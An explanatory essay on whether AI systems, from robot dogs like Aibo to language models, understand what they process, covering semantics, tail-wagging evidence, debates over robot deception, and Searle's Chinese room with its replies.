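# Whether AI systems understand what they process and do

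## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand what they process and do. The question applies both to a toy that responds to touch and to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions, reason and act. The disagreement is partly about how these systems work and partly about what "understand" means.

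A common illustration is a robot dog. Its owner strokes its back, a touch sensor fires, a program runs, a motor swings the tail from side to side, and the owner says "he's happy". People draw that conclusion readily enough for designers to rely on it. In *A Dog Tail for Utility Robots*, Singh and Young (2013) fitted a tail to a working robot because people commonly know that wagging means happy.

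The owner's remark combines three questions. One is whether the dog is happy, as its wagging tail suggests. Roboticists disagree about this. Rosalind Picard, who founded the affective computing group at MIT, said in MIT School of Engineering's *Can we make robots that experience emotions?* (2017) that the program in Sony's robot dog Aibo wags the tail when the owner greets it and stops the tail at "bad dog!", with no conscious experience in either case. Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *Your robot doggie could really be pleased to see you* (2014), had also long distinguished between behaving as if one has feelings and having them, but came to doubt the distinction. He pointed out that an aircraft imitates a bird's flight and also really flies.

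A different question is whether anything inside the robot dog represents the owner or the touch. The touch changed something in the dog's circuit, but a change alone is not enough to represent a hand. Another question is whether the dog understands what it is doing. Its motor controller processes a wag as a series of angles, while the owner sees a greeting.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A phone that unlocks for a single face stores a pattern of that face, but few people think the phone feels happy when it recognizes its owner. A baby who smiles at her mother may well be happy without knowing that her smile shows her mother how she feels.

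### Symbols and what they stand for

A real robot helps to define the terms. Technion's *The Emotional Dog* describes a four-legged robot with a distance sensor, a touch sensor and a program that switches between five labelled states: normal, petted, scared, happy and bored. The robot backs away when something startles it, in the project's phrase, and lies down when "bored".

A *symbol* is a mark or signal that a system handles by its form, such as the word "dog". Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that a speaker can use the word to bring a dog seen earlier to a listener's mind when no dog is in sight. The number that a touch sensor sends to the processor and the label "petted" in the robot's program are also symbols.

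*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for combining and transforming them, regardless of what they mean. (Linguists often use the word more narrowly, for grammar.) A rule such as "if the touch reading is 1, set the state to petted" is syntactic in this sense. Replacing "petted" with "x7" throughout the program would not change how the robot moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* calls processes that respond only to the syntax of symbols "formal symbol manipulation".

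*Semantics* is what symbols mean: what they refer to and what would make them true. Read as a report, "petted" is true if somebody has just stroked the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Technology and Moral Values* gives the example of a string tied round a finger, which can stand for "buy groceries before you come home" but is useful only if someone interprets it correctly. Engineers can do a lot without semantics. Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication deals with how to send symbols reliably over a noisy line, and it works equally well for meaningful messages and gibberish.

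*Reference* is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world that it picks out. If the owner calls the robot Rex, then "Rex" and "the toy I bought in March" both refer to that one machine. The two expressions still differ in meaning, since someone could know where Rex is without knowing when the owner bought it. Reference is therefore only part of semantics.

The term that causes the most trouble is *representation*, which means an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour accordingly, and can be wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that a driver who glances at a car's fuel gauge forms a belief about the fuel, and the gauge is only the vehicle for that belief. The gauge can also be wrong, for example if it sticks at half when the tank is empty. The robot's "petted" state tracks touches and guides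 the legs, but whether it can be wrong about petting depends on what it stands for. If a wet cloth sets off the sensor, the state is wrong if it stands for petting, but not if it stands only for an electrical change at the sensor. We cannot tell from the program alone which description is correct.

Theorists differ on how much it takes for a system's internal states to be about something. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts internal variables as "about" a target, in a minimal sense, when they change systematically with it and the system can use this to predict or act. The paper also ties talk of representation to whether such talk helps us explain or predict what the system will do. It helps little with a one-bit touch flag, because "the switch is on" explains the leg movements just as well. But when a robot builds a map of the flat and plans a route to the kitchen,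 the route is hard to explain without mentioning the map.

However, information that an observer could extract is not enough. Imagine that the robot's battery drains faster on days when its owner is home to play with it. An engineer could work out from the battery log when the owner was home, but no part of the program uses the log for that purpose. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that being able to decode information from a language model's internal states does not show that the model uses it.

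### Hand-written rules and trained models

The Emotional Dog's program runs in a loop. It reads a number from each sensor and checks those numbers, and the timing, against conditions that the programmers wrote. When a condition holds, the program changes the stored state and sends the motors the commands for that state. The robot platform had no built-in movement for reacting to petting, so the developers assembled one from commands that lift one rear leg while the body tilts the other way for balance. The dog also seems to have whims because the developers made its choice of song and dance vary at random, so that it would not feel scripted.

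Engineers specify a language model's architecture rather than writing rules of this kind for it. The architecture is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which are set by a training procedure.

To process the words "The dog wagged its", a language model first splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes what these layers do in the transformer, the standard design. Components called attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text, so the vector at "its" can depend on "dog". Multilayer perceptrons combine this information and add associations stored in the model's weights. Finally, the model gives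 every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in text whose continuation is already known. If the next token is "tail" and the model gave it a probability *p*, the error, or loss, is −ln *p*. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0.11 for 0.9. The training procedure uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, makes small adjustments, and moves on to the next stretch of text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as an approximation to how language continues given its context, not a table of canned completions. Training also changes the vectors for individual words. Words that appear in similar surroundings tend to acquire similar vectors, so "dog" ends up nearer to "puppy" than to "carburettor",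 without a programmer entering a definition of any of them.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they turn people's preferences among answers into a reward signal and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Lin stresses that both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the original model does not remain intact beneath a filter.

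*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the code around a model that turns its output into actions, such as a web search or a call to another program, and returns the result to the model as new input. This loop can run without a person steering it, and reinforcement learning can use the feedback to reward successful actions and make them more likely.

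If a model like this controlled the robot dog, the tail might wag at a kind remark in Portuguese, although nobody wrote a rule for kind remarks or for Portuguese. An engineer can find the line of code that made the Emotional Dog lift its leg. The trained model has no such line, so the engineer has to study its weights and vectors as one would study an unfamiliar organism. Yet each step inside the model is arithmetic that depends only on the numbers. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, concerns whether such processing can amount to a grasp of meaning. The question applies to both designs.

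### Three meanings of "understanding"

The researcher Keyon Vafa told Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) maps the possible meanings, three of which matter most here.

People often use "understanding" to mean an ability. Someone who understands a thing can use it, explain it and cope with new cases of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of engines they have never seen before and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. The philosopher Alison Hills calls the skill involved "cognitive control". I can accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a dim idea of how the reason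 supports the conclusion. Someone who understands that connection can draw further inferences from it. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, fit this sense of the word most directly.

Others mean that a system has the right internal organisation. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so a two-second fall gives 19.6 metres. On one test LOOK-UP scores 83 per cent and EQUATION only 76, because the formula leaves out air friction, which affected the real measurements. A scientist who equates understanding with test performance will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who looks at internal structure will prefer EQUATION because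 it represents how distance depends on time.

The two views can also both favour EQUATION, but for different reasons. If the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry for the fall after 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. On a wider test like this, the ability view favours EQUATION because it can do more, whereas the organisation view would favour it even if nobody ever asked a question that the table could not answer.

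Both views have a known weakness. A system can score well on a test because its developers tuned it to that test, and a person whose brain somehow encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who constantly misapplies it hardly seems to understand the law. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, develop the organisation view for language models and distinguish three grades of understanding. A model may connect the different appearances of one thing under a single internal feature, link such features into facts and track changes in them, or replace many memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

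The remaining sense of understanding is a conscious grasp. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother says that her daughter, who is 13, doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not yet experienced love, not that she misuses the word. The philosopher Henk de Regt has argued, against making experience a requirement, that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people confidently believe they know how pedals drive a bicycle when they do not. These are reasons not to trust the "aha" moment, but they leave open whether a being with no experience of any kind could understand grief.

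Some philosophers add that a system must have a history of the right kind of contact with what it understands. Cheryl Chen of Harvard told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. This condition can be added to any of the three senses.

Much of the public dispute arises because speakers use "understand" in different senses. Lin holds that current language models show substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack understanding of the human, experiential kind. Lin can seem an enthusiast or a sceptic, depending on which half of that view is quoted. Chen and colleagues imagine scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety, one citing its internal states, another its test results, another its history and another its lack of experience. These scientists could agree on every fact and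 still disagree about the answer because they mean different things by "understand".

The choice of sense has practical consequences. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case needs to know something about the process that produced it, because the model's average score on past cases cannot settle the question. Performance may be all that matters for a tool that people can check, but Chen and colleagues suggest that history and experience plausibly count for more in a companion or a therapist. They also recommend specifying the system and what it is supposed to understand before asking whether it does. "Does the robot dog understand?" could refer to the touch program alone or to the dog with a language model attached, and the thing to be understood could be the hand on its back, the movement of its tail, or what a wag means to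 the person watching.

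## What a wagging tail shows in a dog and in a robot

People who take a robot dog's wag for happiness are applying a rule they learned from living dogs, where it is only roughly true. *Why do dogs wag their tails?* (Leonetti, Cimarelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research. Dogs wag most when their owners are present, but they also wag at food, fans and plastic bags. A wag with the tail held low is often a sign of submission. When experimenters withheld food, dogs wagged more if a person was there, which suggests that a wag can be a request. One study found that aggressive dogs wagged more than non-aggressive ones. Wagging often goes with arousal, pleasant or unpleasant, so happiness is only one of several possible explanations.

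### Left and right

The direction of a dog's wag narrows down what it might mean. Scientific American's *Wag the Dog* describes a 2007 experiment in which Angelo Quaranta of the University of Bari, the neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues tested 30 mixed-breed dogs, each in a cage fitted with cameras. Each dog looked through a slat at its owner, a stranger, a cat and an unfamiliar, dominant dog, for a minute each with 90 seconds' rest in between. *If You Want to Know if Spot Loves You So* reports that the dogs wagged vigorously at their owners, moderately at the stranger and more weakly at the cat, and that all these wags leaned to the dogs' own right, but that their wags leaned left when they saw the dominant dog.

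The usual explanation is that each half of the brain largely controls the opposite side of the body. Leonetti and colleagues link wagging more to the right with the left hemisphere and pleasant stimuli, and wagging more to the left with the right hemisphere and things a dog wants to get away from. The cat doesn't fit this neatly. The dogs may have liked it, or they may only have wanted a closer look.

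Dogs respond differently to another dog's wag depending on which side it leans toward. Siniscalchi, Lusito and Vallortigara (2013) tested how dogs reacted to moving images of other dogs whose tails wagged mainly to one side. Some of the images were silhouettes, which hid the other dog's face. The 43 dogs in the experiment wore vests that recorded their heart rates, according to National Geographic's *Left or Right Tail Wags Elicit Different Emotional Responses From Dogs* (2013). They had higher cardiac activity and behaved more anxiously when the wag leaned left.

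Vallortigara thought the wag's lean to one side was probably an automatic result of unequal activity in the two halves of the brain. He did not conclude that dogs mean to tell each other how they feel. If the lean is automatic, a wag can carry information about a dog's state without the dog knowing what its tail conveys.

It is also unclear why dogs wag more often and in more situations than any other canid. Even hand-raised wolf pups almost never wag. Leonetti and colleagues suggest that wagging may be a by-product of selection for tameness. Breeders selected silver foxes for tameness over 40 generations, and the foxes came to wag like dogs although nobody had selected them for wagging. Alternatively, people may have favoured dogs that wagged often and rhythmically because they liked the sight. In that case, human taste partly shaped the dog's wag too, and the contrast with a robot is less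 sharp than it seems.

### How Aibo produced a wag

Sony sold the robot dog Aibo from 1999 to 2006. In *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, Donath (2018) recounts that Aibo's lead inventor, Masahiro Fujita, proposed a pet partly because it was feasible. A pet would not need sophisticated language, and nobody would rely on it for a critical task. It did have to hold its owner's interest, so the designers wanted behaviour that was hard to predict without seeming random.

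*Ethological Modeling and Architecture for an Entertainment Robot* (Arkin, Fujita and colleagues, 2001) draws on the study of animal behaviour to sort what dogs do into subsystems such as investigating, playing, feeding, fighting, seeking comfort and soliciting care. A control program built on this plan has to decide, moment by moment, which of these the robot should do.

Aibo's sensors could detect touch, sound, images and its own balance. Its response depended on both these signals and its internal state. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, lists the components of that state described in Sony's publicity. They included drives such as movement, fear, recharge and search, and six "emotions" (happiness, anger, fear, sadness, surprise and dislike).

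In a program of this kind, a drive or an emotion can simply be a number that the software stores and updates. In *Moving Up the Food Chain*, Arkin describes a six-legged robot modelled on a praying mantis. Its hunger value rises steadily and returns to zero when the robot reaches "prey", which is any orange object that is not too tall. Its fear value jumps when a green "predator" comes into view and returns to zero when the predator is gone. When hungry, the robot heads for an orange object that it would otherwise ignore. Arkin uses "emotion" for internal states that adjust behaviour in this way, and leaves it to others to decide which animals have emotions.

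The program then has to choose an action. In a patent application, Fujita, Takagi and Horinaka describe a tree of candidate behaviours. The candidates' values pass up to the root of the tree, and the choice depends on both the robot's surroundings and its internal state. Different layers handle reflexes and behaviour that draws on memory, so one robot can do both without contradiction.

Suppose the robot always performs the action with the highest score. This rule is much simpler than a real one, and the numbers here are invented. The robot's happiness value is 40, its search drive 55 and its recharge drive 30, so it is looking for its ball. Then its owner strokes its back. The touch raises happiness by 25 and, while the hand stays there, adds another 20 to the score for wagging.

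| Moment | Wag at owner | Look for ball | Go to charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stroke | 40 | 55 | 30 |
| During the stroke | 65 + 20 = 85 | 55 | 30 |
| Still stroking, battery low | 65 + 20 = 85 | 55 | 95 |

The robot stops searching and wags. Later it walks off to its charger with the owner's hand still on its back, and the owner may well think it has had enough petting. Because its behaviour depends on several competing numbers, the same stroke can produce a wag one time and no reaction the next, which makes the robot seem to have moods. Owners could also reinforce the behaviours they liked, so each Aibo gradually became different from the others.

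Aibo's designers also considered timing. Donath writes that Aibo reacted quickly to something like a loud sound but paused before responding to certain other stimuli, as if it were deliberating. When a person hesitates before answering, the delay usually comes from thinking. A processor can establish that 85 is more than 55 in a tiny fraction of a second, and the designers added any further delay for show.

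### How much a wag adds to the evidence

Probability gives a way to compare the two wags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a living dog wags in 80 per cent of its happy moments and in 20 per cent of its other moments. Bayes' rule states how an observer should revise the odds that the dog is happy after seeing it wag:

odds after the wag = odds before the wag × P(wag if happy) ÷ P(wag if not happy)

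Here the wag multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, which is 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. If the dog is in a veterinarian's waiting room and the odds start at 1 to 4, the wag raises them to even. The wag is equally strong evidence in both places, but the conclusion it justifies also depends on the starting odds.

The calculation can also include the wag's direction. Suppose the dog wags to the right in 70 per cent of its happy moments and 5 per cent of its other moments, and to the left in 10 and 15 per cent. The totals are still 80 and 20. A wag to the right multiplies the odds that the dog is happy by 14, while a wag to the left cuts them by a third. An observer who ignores direction counts a left wag as evidence of happiness, although it is weak evidence against it.

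Now take a robot whose tail wags whenever its touch sensor fires, and at no other time. When its owner strokes it, the tail will wag whether or not the robot is happy, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds that it is happy don't change. Being stroked may still make the robot happy, but the owner would need some other reason to think so.

Aibo is a more complicated case, because its wag could reflect a stored happiness value. If the robot wags only when that value is above 60, a wag is excellent evidence that the value is above 60. But watching the tail more closely will not show whether a high value could be a feeling. Looking at the rest of the robot doesn't help much either. Aibo also expressed its "emotions" with its eyes, body movements and musical tones, but if these and the wag all depend on one stored value, they are not separate pieces of evidence for a feeling.

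Real figures to replace 80 and 20 would be hard to get for the dog too, because a researcher would have to identify its happy moments without looking at its tail. The researcher could use the situation, the dog's heart rate, whether it approaches or backs away, and its biological similarity to us. None of these measures happiness directly. Our confidence that dogs are sometimes happy rests on how well this evidence fits together, and this evidence is also why a wag counts as a sign of happiness.

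### How people read robot dogs

Most people do not calculate probabilities when a robot wags its tail at them. *Does a "robot dog" need legs, ears, and tail?* (Lakatos, Holthaus and colleagues, 2025) reports how 111 children aged 7 to 10 at a British primary school interpreted two robots. Miro-E is small and has wheels, movable ears and a tail. Unitree Go1 walks on four legs but has no tail, ears or movable head. In groups of five or six, the children watched each robot act out the same story with an experimenter. In the story, the robot wanted a ball on a high shelf, led the experimenter to it, received it, played with it for a minute and then lost it again.

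When the robot got the ball, 89 per cent of the children described Miro as happy or excited, and 88 per cent described Unitree that way. Guessing would have produced about 40 per cent, because two of the five available answers counted as success. The story also helped, because a child who knows that someone badly wanted a ball can guess how they feel on getting it without looking at their ears. The researchers suggest testing robots that show the wrong emotion, such as sadness on being given the ball.

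The end of the story is better evidence that the display itself matters, because both robots lost the ball in the same way. Miro lowered its head and tail and half closed its eyes, while Unitree moved slowly to a corner and lay down. A large majority of children described Miro as sad. A smaller majority described Unitree that way, and many children said it had shown no emotion.

The children were more cautious when asked whether the robot had "its own emotions". On a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes), Miro averaged 3.60 and Unitree 3.25, and the oldest group was less willing than the younger ones to credit Unitree with emotions. On whether the robot was alive, the averages fell to 2.22 for Miro and 2.51 for Unitree, so the robot that seemed more emotional also seemed less alive. Many of these children could evidently recognise a happy display without being sure that anyone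 was happy, and they did not treat having emotions and being alive as the same thing. A human operator controlled the robot during the demonstrations, so the bouncing that looked like joy need not have come from any emotion variable inside it.

Adults who lived with Aibo had far longer to form an opinion. Donath reports that many called their robots beloved pets or members of the family, and that some played with them for about an hour on a typical day. In 2015 a Japanese temple held a funeral for 19 Aibos that no longer worked. Donath points out that Japan also has farewell rites for broken needles, worn-out instrument strings and old glasses, so the funeral alone doesn't show that the owners believed their robots had feelings. Donath also cites 2003 work by Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and a colleague, in which many owners gave convenience as a reason for choosing a robot. They said they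 loved their pet, but they also liked being able to turn it off when they went on holiday, which suggests that most of them didn't think it might miss them.

Donath still sees an important difference between Aibo and the needle. People have to use imagination to find a personality in a needle, but Aibo's designers built the robot so that its owner would find one without trying.

### Whether the display deceives

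Sony's publicity went further than Aibo's design, describing the robot as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". The philosopher Sparrow argues that robot pets sold this way involve their owners in a delusion. He starts from the claim that such robots feel nothing. To love one as people love a dog, he says, an owner must believe at some level that it loves them back, and that belief is false. He holds that we have a weak duty to see the world accurately. An owner who puts time and affection into such a relationship fails in that duty, and a company that intends or foresees this does wrong. Sparrow does not object to robot dogs as toys, and he accepts that his argument would no longer apply if engineers gave a robot a real personality.

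The step about belief is the most open to doubt. Aibo's owners knew that they had bought a machine, and people become attached to cars and old jeans without expecting anything in return. Sparrow answers that owners who really love a robot as they would a dog must subconsciously hold the mistaken belief. That may be true of some owners, but the claim is very hard to test, because an owner could sincerely deny the belief and still hold it.

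Sparrow also compares the robots to a virtual-reality machine that convinces a bedridden grandparent that they are out dancing and skiing. He thinks most people would find this an unacceptable response to loneliness, however happy it made the grandparent. The comparison is weaker for owners who know what the robot is and enjoy the performance than for owners who are fooled.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to. Their main opponents, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. On that view Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, deceives nobody, because its makers never meant anyone to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply with examples of deception that nobody planned. Birds leave the viceroy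 butterfly alone because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia come to believe that an ordinary toy doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it. Likewise, if a robot's appearance leads someone to believe that it cares about them, they are deceived, whatever the manufacturer intended.

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that how wrong the deception is depends on the harm it is likely to cause. An audience that enjoys a robot show as it would a magic trick is not harmed, and Paro can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. However, relatives might visit an old woman less often because she seems to have a companion, or a child might confide in a toy that passes the secrets on to a company. They admit that some of their warnings about children are speculative, since no ethics committee would let researchers test them by raising children among robots.

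In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher rejects the starting point these critics share. He distinguishes a robot that hides a capacity it has from one that seems to have a state it lacks. He considers hiding a capacity the more serious wrong, a kind of betrayal, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. He thinks a robot that merely acts fond of its owner is usually not deceiving anyone.

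Danaher's reason is a position he calls ethical behaviourism. He knows from the inside that he loves his partner, but she can only go by how he behaves, and the same is true of everyone. Behaviour is therefore the best evidence we have of what others feel, at least for deciding how to treat them. Some people would give more weight to biology or to having a brain. Danaher points to people who have much less brain tissue than normal but behave much like anyone else, and nobody discounts their feelings after learning what their brain scans show. He claims only that consistent and complete behaviour is enough to justify believing in feelings, not that feelings *are* behaviour.

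"Complete" is a demanding condition. Danaher says that before we conclude a robot can see, we should check whether its gaze follows us and whether it can describe what we are wearing, because painted eyes should not convince us. By the same standard, a wag alone is poor evidence of happiness, so even Danaher's view gives the owner of a simple touch-activated dog little reason to think it is happy.

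The real disagreement is about a robot that passes every such check. Danaher would take its affection as genuine. A critic can answer that we often know why a robot behaves as it does. If engineers added a pause because pauses look thoughtful, that fully explains the pause, and we don't need to suppose any thought behind it. This seems right about Aibo, but it is less decisive in general. If people did breed dogs for their wagging, then wagging also spread because people liked it, and we do not conclude that dogs are never pleased to see us. Knowing that someone shaped a signal for effect weakens it as evidence, but how much depends on whether the signal is still connected to anything else inside the animal or robot.

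Alan Winfield explains his doubts in a piece for Robohub, starting from the same comparison with dogs. We say that a dog behaves as if it is pleased to see us because it really is pleased, and as evidence we point to its behaviour and the body chemistry it shares with us. Winfield suspects that we insist on the chemistry partly because we want to reserve feelings for living things. But he does not think that engineers can produce feelings just by programming a robot to act as if it had them, so a stored happiness value and a well-timed wag would not be enough. In his view, the robot would need a model of itself that it could use to predict how its own and others' actions would affect it. Such a robot might show something like regret at being switched off.

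A colleague objected that a robot of this kind might have artificial empathy but not artificial emotion. Winfield replied that he was not sure he understood emotions well enough to argue.

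## Whether following rules can amount to understanding

Winfield thought a robot might come to have something like feelings if its program included a model of the robot itself. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that no program is enough on its own. His main example was understanding a language, but he thought the same reasoning applied to love and pain.

Searle's immediate target was a group of programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate the hamburger, but people infer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer questions like this because they stored a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the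 stories. Searle called this position "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters in one batch with characters in another purely by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. He follows the rules and hands back the characters the rules specify, which the people outside call answers. He also gets stories and questions in English, and answers those too. In time, his answers in Chinese look from outside as good as a native speaker's, and as good as his answers in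 English. But he understands only the English stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

Searle concluded that a computer running Schank's program doesn't understand the story either, because it has nothing that he didn't have in the room. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, as he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he said the computer understands nothing at all, just like his car and his adding machine.

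Searle concluded only that running the right program is not enough for understanding, whatever runs it. He did not deny that a machine can think, since he thought that brains are machines and that they think. He also left open whether something with a different chemistry, such as a Martian, could understand.

### The argument as numbered premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

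1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not the same thing as minds, and are not enough to produce them.

The Emotional Dog illustrates the first premise, since its program would work just as well with "x7" in place of "petted". Searle illustrates the second with the example of thinking about an election. Words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

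Searle's argument depends mostly on its third premise. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, said this premise carries 90 per cent of the weight and accused Searle of assuming what he had to prove. Classical AI research rested on the hypothesis that the right arrangement of symbol handling, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce thought, and Searle's premise simply denies this.

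In the same article, Searle described the third premise as something the room had demonstrated, as true by definition at one level, and as a logical truth. If it is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, and we can't infer from the definition what a running machine will or won't produce. "Water" and "H₂O" have different definitions too, but they refer to the same substance. If the room is supposed to prove the premise, the proof rests on one man who can't tell what his symbols mean. His story makes the premise attractive but doesn't establish it, because going from him to every possible program requires the further assumption that any understanding in the room would have to be his.

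*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a shorter version that makes this assumption easier to see. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. The room directly supports the second premise. A defender of strong AI can revise the first to say that running the program makes something understand Chinese, though not necessarily the person running it.

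Another of Searle's arguments for the third premise does not depend on what the man knows. Suppose the man treats the Chinese characters as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing about the shapes makes one reading correct. Like ink on a page, they have only *borrowed meaning*, which comes from whoever interprets them, whereas thoughts have *original meaning*. A thought about lunch is about lunch whether or not anyone interprets it.

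This is better support than the man's ignorance, but it leaves out what the shapes do. Suppose the incoming characters depend on the weather, and people can reliably use the outgoing ones to decide whether to take an umbrella. The weather reading, unlike the chess reading, explains why the room is useful. Philosophers disagree about whether such connections can give a symbol original meaning.

### Something other than the man

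The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle also thought the reply would give minds to far too many things. His stomach, for example, takes something in, transforms it and produces an output, so one could describe it as running a program.

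Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rules works only if a person must understand whatever any part of him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejected that assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them if asked. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compared the man who has memorised the program to someone with multiple personalities.

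Searle considered whether one man could contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He argued that they would be nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the Chinese characters, and the dispute is about whether anything else in him knows more.

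A related reply is that a running program might create a distinct "virtual" mind, and that this mind, rather than the man or the room, would be what understands. Similarly, one games console can run two characters, one clever and one stupid, and neither is the console. Cole imagines a full conversation with questions in Chinese such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or his breakfast, and would not draw on his memories or opinions. If the room also answered questions in Korean, those answers might express different memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese.

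If this is right, the man would not know Chinese whether or not the program had created a mind that knew it, so his ignorance is not evidence for either side.

Searle's answer to the two-subsystem version also applies here. The only reason to suppose that such a mind exists is that the room gives good answers, and he was challenging that kind of evidence. This is a fair objection to Cole's questions, which do not show that a second mind exists, because a character in a game can have a height and a favourite breakfast without understanding anything. But Searle claimed to have shown that no program could by itself create a second mind, and a lack of good evidence for one does not establish that.

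### Robots and simulated brains

Most people learned what a hamburger is by seeing, making or eating one, but the man in the room has never connected a Chinese character with any such experience. According to the robot reply, putting the computer in a body with a camera, arms and legs would fix this. Searle first pointed out that this concedes his main claim, because understanding now depends on more than the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head, receiving some characters from the camera and handing out others that move the legs. He doesn't know where the first come from or what the second do, so he only has more characters to match.

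The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that a computer needs the right causal connections to the world to understand. He agreed that a man passing notes inside a robot's head is not one of them, but this does not show that no connection would work. Searle's first answer is still a good one against anyone who thinks a program is enough by itself. It is much less useful for judging whether a robot dog or a language model with a camera understands, because it leaves open that a program together with the right connections could understand.

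Another reply has the computer simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

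The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's evidence is different in the plumbing case. In the original room, he could report that he understood no Chinese. Here he relies on our sense that plumbing can't understand anything, which may not be reliable. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see nothing that looked more like understanding, yet people do understand.

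Several philosophers have asked what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. The person would go on talking as before. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that Searle's view seems to imply that the person would at some stage stop meaning anything by the words. Many people find this incredible, but it is not a contradiction, and nobody could test for it by listening, because the speech would stay the same. The example is also better evidence that a brain's organisation matters than that a program is enough for understanding, since the devices are physical parts of a living body.

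Searle agreed that if a robot had a simulated brain and behaved just like a human being, we would reasonably credit it with a mind, until we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He thought dogs were different. We credit them with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

However, learning how something works does not always show that it has no mind. A complete account of a dog's neurons would also explain everything the dog does, but we would not conclude that the dog had never wanted food. The fact that a program explains a system's behavior rules out understanding only if a program cannot produce understanding, which is what Searle was trying to prove.

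### The luminous room

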